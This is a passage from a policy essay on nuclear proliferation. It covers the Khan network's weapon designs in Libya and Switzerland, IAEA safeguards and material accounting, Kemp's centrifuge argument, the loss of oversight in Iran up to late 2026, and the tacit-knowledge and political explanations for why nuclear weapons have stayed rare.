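Libya received the weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. It said it did no work on the design, and IAEA inspectors found no sign of any. They also judged that Libya could not have made the components of a weapon. Libya had few documents from the earlier years, so the IAEA often concluded only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase the agency uses when it cannot fully confirm a statement.

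The weapon documents were worth little to Libya at this stage under the formula from the Soviet case, max(D, M) + A. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble its enrichment plant if it had continued and nobody had exposed the network. M, the time needed for fissile material, was therefore at least that long. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had needed about three years to produce a design on paper. If a Libyan team could have done the same in four or five, the Chinese design would not have given Libya a bomb any sooner.

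Four or five years may be too short an estimate. Libya had spent three years getting one ready-made centrifuge to work, and the newer ones still lacked their most difficult parts. But the network was offering to help assemble and run the plant, so Libya's past record may be a poor guide. Libya ended the programme before anyone could test the estimate. Its failure up to 2003 fits premise 3 well, but it decided to stop for political reasons.

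### The weapon designs in Libya and Switzerland

Libya handed over its weapon documents in two plastic shopping bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. Warrick and Slevin describe printed and handwritten papers, many of them "copies of copies of copies". A few key parts were missing. The Libyan scientists had not noticed, and said they had not studied the documents seriously.

Investigators thought that someone might have lost the missing parts, or that the sellers might have been holding them back until Libya paid more. Some officials thought the network had included the design as a bonus with the enrichment equipment, "the cherry on the sundae". In *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, Albright (2008) also thinks the design helped Khan persuade customers to buy the more expensive centrifuges. No public price list confirms this, but if they are right, the sellers, who dealt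 in both kinds of information, expected to make their money from the means of producing material rather than from the design.

The IAEA put Libya's documents under seal and the United States took them to Washington for safekeeping. But they were photocopies, so other copies had probably existed.

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and papers from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, whom they suspected of helping to supply Libya. The encrypted files totaled more than 1,000 megabytes and included weapon designs more advanced than the one in Libya. A senior IAEA official told Albright that he doubted the Tinners had the only copies. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the same design was reportedly on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. It is unclear whether Iran or North Korea ever received it.

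Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. Khan denied supplying the plans in an interview reported in Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. But Albright says that when the IAEA told Pakistani officials about the files, they realised the designs must have come from their own arsenal.

The United States suggested that Switzerland give the plans to a nuclear-armed state, where Swiss prosecutors could consult them. Instead, the Swiss cabinet ordered all the evidence destroyed in November 2007. The order included files unrelated to weapon design because nobody had sorted them in time. When President Pascal Couchepin announced this in May 2008, he said that the plans might fall into terrorists' hands and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them, Swissinfo reported.

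A Swiss parliamentary oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, disagreed. Its report, *Affaire Tinner* (2009), called the destruction disproportionate, saying that there had been no serious security alert and that the government could have guarded the files better. The delegation also saw no compelling reason in international law to stop prosecutors from using the plans as evidence. A diplomat told Crail that a country able to protect so many bank accounts could "guard a few CDs", and suspected that the government wanted to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. Albright says that the CIA had recruited the family, but that the Tinners apparently never told the agency about the weapon designs.

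At the end of 2008, the federal prosecutor's office found copies of some of the destroyed files in its archive, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The government wanted to destroy these too, but the courts wanted them as evidence. According to DW, police acting on a court order seized a safe that held the key to the documents. The government eventually gave prosecutors a version with the sensitive passages replaced. The Tinners accepted a plea bargain in 2012 and did not have to return to prison. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that officials destroyed the copies while IAEA representatives watched, after the judgments became final in 2013.

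Switzerland therefore needed more than five years to destroy the weapon plans it held, and could do nothing about any copies elsewhere.

### How far leaked production information weakens premise 3

Khan's sales show that a government can fail to stop the spread of fissile material even if it loses none of its own. Urenco kept its uranium, but Pakistan used Urenco's technology to produce its own enriched uranium. We therefore cannot assume in Premise 3 that fissile material will always be equally hard to make.

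The reduction was slow, however. Pakistan needed about ten years after the theft to make enough uranium for a weapon, even with a capable nuclear establishment and willing suppliers. Iran had no known weapon 16 years after it began dealing with Khan. Libya had not enriched any uranium almost 20 years after his first offer, although it did not try very hard for part of that time. All three had to buy or make large quantities of equipment, which other governments could find and, in the case of the *BBC China*, seize.

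Squassoni thinks that a seller like Khan undermines the case for controls on suppliers. The case is that technology will eventually leak, but slowing it down gives governments time to persuade a country not to build weapons. A supplier who can provide everything takes that time away. This is a serious worry, but Khan could not provide everything. He failed to deliver the rotating parts that Libya needed, and the delay left time for negotiations that ended its programme. Governments also had plenty of time to dissuade Pakistan, but the United States stopped pressing it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

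The difficulties of running a secret programme are also easier to see in hindsight. Western intelligence missed Khan's change from buyer to seller, and North Korea's progress remained unclear after his arrest. These examples come from programmes that investigators eventually discovered, so they may make secret enrichment look easier to detect than it is. No new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2006, which is somewhat reassuring, but a country could have learned to enrich uranium without testing a weapon.

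The IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information on enrichment and weapon design was in electronic form and easy to pass on. Governments could not recover all of it, and much of the effort after Khan was exposed went into tightening export controls on the equipment a buyer would still need.

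## Fissile material: why it is hard to make and how it is watched

Khan's customers could copy a centrifuge drawing in minutes, but they then had to build a plant and run it for years to enrich uranium. Premise 3, that nuclear weapons have stayed rare because fissile material is hard to make and is controlled, depends on this difference between copying a design and producing the material.

### The case that material is the barrier

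The Manhattan Project's spending gives a rough measure of how hard fissile material is to make. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion. About 63 per cent of that went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

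These shares are probably higher than a later country's would be. The Americans were in a hurry and did not know which method of enrichment would work, so they paid for several at once. But two decades later, the cost estimate in the Nth Country report also put plutonium production far above everything else. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) still called producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

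Weapon designers can work in an ordinary office, but making fissile material leaves traces at nearly every stage. It requires ore, which has to be mined and milled. Reactors give off heat that satellites can pick up, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas detectable from a distance. Enrichment once needed enormous amounts of power. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that the wartime effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Countries without much industry also have to import special metals, pumps and electronics, and the sellers or their governments may notice.

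Other governments can then try to stop the work they have detected by refusing export licences, seizing cargoes, threatening sanctions or bombing the plant, as Israel did with reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

All nine nuclear-armed states built plants to make their own fissile material, including Pakistan, which reportedly also got some from China. Smugglers have stolen small amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but no government or terrorist group is known to have made a weapon from stolen material.

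### From buying up ore to inspecting plants

General Groves first tried to control the supply of uranium ore. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium abroad, mainly from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known deposit. The plan depended on good ore being scarce, but it was scarce only because few people had looked for it. By June 1946, prospectors were finding the large deposits in eastern Germany that supplied the Soviet programme.

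A more ambitious idea came in 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. One of them, Robert Oppenheimer, supplied many of the ideas. That March, the State Department published their work, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

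The consultants rejected a scheme in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check compliance. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapon material, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. Each government would also suspect that its rivals were preparing to break the promise, and would want to be ready to do the same.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would control uranium ore and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. Countries could do the rest themselves. A country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. Inspectors would only have to find the plant, which is much easier than proving what the country intended to do with it. The scheme also did not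 depend on keeping bomb design secret.

Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks failed.

Governments later settled for something close to the scheme the consultants had rejected. President Eisenhower offered in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, and in 1957 governments founded the IAEA to promote that technology and check how countries used it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They may still enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and they may leave the treaty on three months' notice.

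This arrangement lets a country own the plants that the consultants thought too dangerous for any country to own. Its decisive advantage over their plan was that most governments were willing to sign it.

The treaty said little about what exporters should refuse to sell. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will export only under safeguards, and promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 they added goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Such a list might have helped the Dutch government in the 1970s, when it could only ask firms not to send centrifuge tubes to Pakistan. But the group's rules are voluntary, and each member enforces them through its own law. In 2008 the members made an exception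 that let them sell civilian nuclear goods to India, which had never joined the NPT.

### Safeguards step by step

Safeguards start with a country declaring the design of its nuclear plants to the IAEA and regularly accounting for the material in them. The older rules normally required the country to describe a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the current rules require this as soon as it decides to build.

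Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count containers, weigh some, and measure radiation to estimate what is inside. They send small samples to laboratories for more exact results. A big plant has too many items to measure them all, so inspectors choose some at random, and the operator cannot predict which.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and if it is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls the unbroken record that seals and cameras provide "continuity of knowledge". If someone removes the cameras, inspectors can later measure what they find, but they may never learn what happened while the cameras were gone.

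Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for nuclear material that a country has not declared. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories examine particles too small to see. The particles can show how far uranium was enriched without showing who enriched it. In 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, although Iran had not declared making any. Iran said the traces came from imported second-hand parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence mostly supported this. The parts came through Khan's network, and some of the network's centrifuges had already run in Pakistan.

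Before the 1990s, inspectors mostly visited sites that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret programme. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites.

The IAEA measures missing material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and some critics consider them too high. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need a lot more work before it could be used in a weapon.

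The IAEA aims only to detect a loss of fissile material. It has no police to stop material from leaving a site, and its statute leaves punishment to governments. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities, and that the agency drew conclusions for 179 states.

### A material balance with invented numbers

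Accountants for nuclear material use a formula that would suit a warehouse:

gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The official term for the gap is "material unaccounted for". It can differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything, because each measurement has some error and a little material sticks to pipes and filters. Suppose a plant handling plutonium reports the following figures for one year, each with a standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in that figure.

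| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Receipts | 200.0 | 1.0 |
| Shipments | 190.0 | 1.0 |
| Closing stock | 67.0 | 0.4 |

The gap is 60 + 200 − 190 − 67 = 3 kilograms. To judge it, inspectors need the standard error of the gap itself. If the four errors are independent, their squares add up:

0.3² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 0.4² = 2.25.

The square root is 1.5 kilograms, so the gap is twice its standard error. If nothing were missing, measurement error would produce a gap at least this large about once in 44 balances.

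Inspectors have to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. With a low threshold, they would accuse many honest operators. Suppose they choose three standard errors, or 4.5 kilograms. The 3-kilogram gap would not trigger an alarm, though they might well remeasure some items. If someone had removed a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, the gap would probably be near 8, and the alarm would go off about 99 times in 100.

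The method works much less well at a bigger plant. If every figure in the table is ten times larger, errors included, the standard error of the gap rises to 15 kilograms and the threshold to 45. If someone then removed 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off less than once in 100 times. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, which is a thousand significant quantities, so an error of one per cent would equal ten of them.

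Operators can reduce the problem by measuring more precisely and closing the material balance more often. Inspectors also use cameras and monitor the flow of material, so a thief would have to evade these checks as well as hide the loss in the accounts. But although fissile material can be counted, a count at a large plant can be accurate to within a percentage point and still be too rough to show the loss of enough material for one bomb.

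### Where control failed

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, before the IAEA existed, and there were no international inspectors to check that India kept its promise.

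France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s and helped build an underground reprocessing plant there. American experts visited Dimona during the 1960s but did not find the plant. Pakistan relied on European suppliers and, after 1979, on American tolerance.

None of these three countries has joined the NPT, so the IAEA never had the right to inspect all of their material. In each case the main failure came earlier, when other governments supplied the technology or tolerated its use.

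North Korea did join the treaty, in 1985, and let inspectors in from 1992. It declared it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted, and therefore probably had more. North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites that could have settled the matter, and in 1993 it threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it froze its reactor under a deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed in 2002, it expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It tested a weapon in October 2006.

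Safeguards in North Korea succeeded at detection. Inspectors found the discrepancy about 14 years before the test, but other governments did not find a way to stop the program in that time. "Governments could control it" in premise 3 therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence, that governments could detect fissile material production and that they could stop it. They could often detect it, but they stopped it much less reliably.

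### Kemp's argument about the centrifuge

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. He thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and that even detecting fissile material production has become difficult.

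The basic centrifuge has not changed since the 1960s, while countries have become more capable. Kemp therefore argues that nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or export-controlled materials. If so, a supplier's refusal to sell makes little difference.

The centrifuge also leaves fewer traces than the wartime plants did. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp describes a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. It would be hard to spot by satellite. Kemp concludes that institutions built around controlling technology will be inadequate, and that governments may have to return to addressing why countries want the bomb.

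According to MIT News's summary, he argues that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Defenders of export controls can accept this and still support the controls because they value delay, much as Groves did. A country that avoids every controlled item has to use simpler machines and learn to build them itself. If it imports parts to save time, it risks being exposed, as Libya was when the authorities searched the *BBC China*.

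Libya's long failure to build a working centrifuge, even with a foreign expert, also casts some doubt on Kemp's claim about what nearly all states can do. Kemp could fairly answer that Libya was less capable than most and often half-hearted. He could also say that Pakistan imported parts because it was in a hurry, so its imports do not prove that it needed them. But an organisation may still take a very long time to build a design that is within reach on paper, and the $20 million figure does not show how long.

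In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins is sympathetic to Kemp but doubts that one article can settle a dispute that has divided American specialists since 1945. Outsiders may be unable to settle part of it, because if secret centrifuge plants are as hard to detect as Kemp believes, the absence of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

Kemp's count of 14 countries may weaken premise 3 more than it weakens the case for export controls. Most countries that learned to build centrifuges do not have nuclear weapons, so technical difficulty fails to explain other cases besides the Netherlands and Germany.

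### Iran from 2003 to the attacks

Inspectors first went to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2003. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had halted work on the weapon itself that autumn, but it continued to develop enrichment. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

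A 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. The IAEA says that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level.

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and uranium at 60 per cent has already had most of the enrichment needed to reach that level. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 per cent and about 988 to reach 60 per cent. It would then have to remove only about four more to reach 90 per cent.

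Inspectors were losing track of Iran's nuclear programme well before anyone attacked it. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and after that the IAEA could not visit the workshops that made centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. According to the IAEA (2025), it lost count of the centrifuges Iran had made as a result, and nobody will be able to restore that record.

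On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The finding grew out of years of questions about uranium traces that inspectors had found through environmental sampling at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026.

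### What the attacks destroyed and what is missing

Before June 2025 Iran had three enrichment plants operating at Natanz and Fordow. Strikes that month destroyed or badly damaged all three, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since the first attacks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported. Satellite images are fairly good evidence for plants whose locations are known.

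They are less useful for a fourth plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to examine it in June 2025 but cancelled when the war began. Iran has since said that the attacks hit the plant too. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), published on 13 November, reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

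Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, have also found a new underground site that Iran is building quickly near Isfahan and Natanz. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) reports that they consider its purpose unclear and cannot rule out a nuclear one. It may equally be for missiles. Satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance and the road leading to it, but analysts have to guess what the rooms inside are used for.

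The missing uranium is a separate problem from the damaged plants. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or slightly more than ten significant quantities. Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the grade usually used in weapons.

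Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where all of its highly enriched uranium is. The Straits Times reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The agency knows that Iran stored some in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in satellite images. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran has since collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches to its uranium. This would make it harder for anyone else to remove the material, and American intelligence sources thought it might also help Iran claim that it couldn't reach the stock itself. Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is also unaccounted for, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

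Inspectors have an opening stock for Iran's material balance but no closing stock, so they cannot calculate whether any material is missing. The IAEA told its board in November 2026 that it could not rule out diversion by Iran, which is a weaker claim than saying that Iran had diverted material. Before the war, the agency had reported "no indication" of a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon. But it usually aims to detect a loss of such material within about a month, and by November it had not checked for some 17 months.

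The attacks left much of Iran's expertise in place, though nobody has published a good measure of how much. Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) gives the Iranian government's view in its title. But Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and is unlikely to contradict the government, and the attackers killed scientists as well as damaging buildings. Grossi, who has less reason to exaggerate Iran's resilience, came to a similar conclusion after the first strikes. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported him as saying that the strikes had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire a weapon, but that a country past a certain threshold of knowledge and technology can rebuild.

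The time Iran would now need for fissile material, M in the formula from the Soviet case, depends on how these losses combine. If Iran can reach the 60 per cent uranium and has a small set of working centrifuges, M could be quite short, because most of the enrichment is already done. If it cannot reach that uranium, the same centrifuges would have to start from less enriched uranium and would need much longer. If it has the uranium but no working centrifuges, it would have to build some first, though its experience would help. Outsiders cannot rule out any of these cases, partly because they lost count of the centrifuges in 2022.

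### The dispute over inspectors

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Since the second round of attacks, they have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September 2026. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council again. Any binding measure there needs nine votes and no veto (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which both hold vetoes, voted against the referral.

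Iran's ambassador to the agency says the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran's president has said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran, China and Russia asked in November for an end to hostilities and guarantees against new attacks before inspections resumed, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi has suggested gradual steps. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still refusing inspections, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

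The Iranian case supports the physical half of premise 3. Centrifuge halls are large and fixed, so an air force can wreck them, and Iran has no known weapon more than twenty years after inspectors first went to Natanz. The case is less encouraging about control, because Iran could remove the cameras when it chose to, and the attacks that damaged its plants also drove out the inspectors who had been measuring its uranium. If inspectors return and the 60 per cent enriched uranium Iran shows them weighs less than 440.9 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble or somewhere else.

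## Other explanations: tacit knowledge and political restraint

Nuclear weapons might have stayed rare even if fissile material had been easier to make. Building a weapon may take skill that people cannot learn from documents, or most governments able to build one may not have wanted one. Premise 3 is that limited access to fissile material was the main reason weapons stayed rare, so it has to fit the historical record better than tacit knowledge or political restraint does.

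### The argument that skill is the barrier

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that can't be fully written down. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which few riders could explain and nobody teaches with a long list of instructions. If they are right, a government that steals weapon designers' documents gets only part of what it needs.

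The history of Los Alamos is some evidence for this. MacKenzie makes a version of the same argument in *Knowing Machines*, where he writes that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff. Some were there because the project had decided to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had badly underestimated.

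MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who still relied on judgement even though they had enormous computer programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried and failed to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook.

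Many of the designers had a motive to stress the need for judgement, since they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that their skills would fade without testing. But MacKenzie reports that the minority who favoured a ban agreed that judgement was needed. A more serious problem with this testimony is that the designers had spent their careers on very refined weapons. A beginner's bomb would be cruder, and its builders could get away with more mistakes.

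The history of later programmes is therefore better evidence, and MacKenzie's dates for six of them are in the table below.

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Help with the weapon's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
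| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Notes left behind by Soviet designers |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Unclear |

Every later country took longer than the first to build a bomb, although each knew that it was possible and some had a good deal of help. Britain, for example, had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who was also spying for the Soviet Union, was especially useful. But the British found that they knew what many parts should be like without knowing how to make them, and they ended up with a different design. An early plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment, including reactors, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone.

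Lack of skill also caused problems for Americans. Staff at the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952, could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, takes this as proof that well-trained people with all the documents can still struggle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried kind of design, which a country that wanted only one reliable bomb would not have done.

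### Separating skill from material

Most first tests by new nuclear states have worked, which counts against the tacit knowledge argument. MacKenzie concedes that all those before his book seem to have succeeded. The clearest exception came later, in 2006, when North Korea's test "essentially fizzled", according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), although American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that the country had one or two weapons.

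MacKenzie and Spinardi can answer that countries tested only after years of practice had given them the skill. Their claim would then be that missing skill causes delay, but the dates in the table cannot show how much. The dates give only the total in the formula used for the Soviet bomb, max(D, M) + A. A country that took nine years may have finished its design early and spent the rest of the time waiting for uranium. MacKenzie accepts this and says the record cannot show how long the design work would have taken alone.

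The few cases where the builders already had fissile material are more informative. Livermore could draw on the American stock and had its first successful test in March 1955, about two and a half years after it opened. Pakistan reportedly had its Chinese blueprint and uranium from 1982. MacKenzie cites an American report that the Pakistanis took several years to master part of the design, and Dennis concludes that the Chinese gift had little effect on their speed. Iraq had some highly enriched reactor fuel, bought legally under safeguards, and after invading Kuwait in 1990 it began a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb. Hymans says the programme had badly stalled by the time the Gulf War ended, though it was then only about half a year old.

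None of these cases is a clean test. Livermore was being ambitious, the Pakistani story depends heavily on Khan's own account, and Iraq ran out of time. Still, they suggest that missing skill delays a competent programme by months or a few years. Dennis reaches a similar view from the wider record, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper".

Skill matters for making fissile material too. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves although the engineers had plenty of written information. The cause was the way technicians handled the parts during assembly. The engineers probably spent weeks and lost a number of machines finding this out. The difficulty of making material in premise 3 is therefore partly a shortage of skill, so the two explanations overlap.

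Carrigan also finds that successful programmes almost never recruit foreigners for important work. Instead, they send their own scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and bring them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne in the United States. Dennis mentions a possible exception, an allegation that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised part of the work. After 1991 Western governments paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home, while Russia went on training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

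### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could partly be "uninvented", because skill that exists only in people can disappear with them. If all governments disarmed and the last designers retired without training anyone, the physics textbooks and perhaps the drawings would remain, but a government that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat much of the original work. Other governments might notice before it finished. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of skill in a broader account of how a country could make disarmament hard to reverse.

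MacKenzie himself sets out the idea's limits. A government that knows a bomb is possible will persist where the first designers might have given up. Some of the skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and in ordinary military work. A group content with a crude weapon might also avoid most of the effort of a national programme, though nobody is known to have tried to build one this way. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued in the 1970s that anyone with the material could easily build such a weapon, while Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb made in a garage. Taylor later co-authored a study that gave more weight to the skills required.

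For this reason MacKenzie still regards control of fissile material as the key part of the existing system, even though he thinks governments have neglected skill. Someone who could buy the material illegally would have much less reason to build a large organisation around it, and the skill barrier would be lower than it appears from the national programmes.

### Badly managed programmes

Hymans thinks the skill of individuals matters less than how a government treats them. Seven countries began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten projects begun since then, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's had no final result.

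Such a large difference is unlikely to be luck. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 16 projects other than Iran's, the chance that all seven early projects succeeded would be about 1 in 95. But this does not establish the cause. The countries that started first may have been the most capable, or the later ones may have faced stricter controls.

Hymans argues that controls came too late to explain the slowdown in weapons programmes, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. He blames political leaders who ran their programmes by fear. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team when the first machine would run. The scientist told him one year, though he privately expected it to take two. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive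 part cracked on its first test. Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars without making any weapons-grade uranium.

Hymans draws the same lesson from Yugoslavia and Argentina in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, according to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Wealth does not seem to explain which countries succeeded, since China built a bomb soon after a famine, while Iraq and oil-rich Libya failed.

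The Soviet Union is a difficult case for Hymans. Its physicists worked for Beria in fear of their lives, yet they built a bomb in only four years. Hymans replies that they kept their professional independence within the police state, and cites David Holloway in support. He may be right, but the case shows how hard it is to judge a programme's management without knowing the result, since almost any failed programme will look badly run in hindsight.

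Even if Hymans is right, material is still part of the explanation. Kamel's bullying mostly delayed uranium enrichment, so it lengthened M in the formula. Badly run organisations could not produce the material at all, though well-run ones managed it in several years. The same thing happened in Libya, where inspectors found much of Khan's equipment still in its packing crates.

### How many states stopped

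Forecasters expected far more nuclear-armed states than there are. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that he was "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of the four he counted at the time, and 15 or 20 by 1975. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier warning that cited "new inventions" and put the number at 10, 15 or 20 by 1964.

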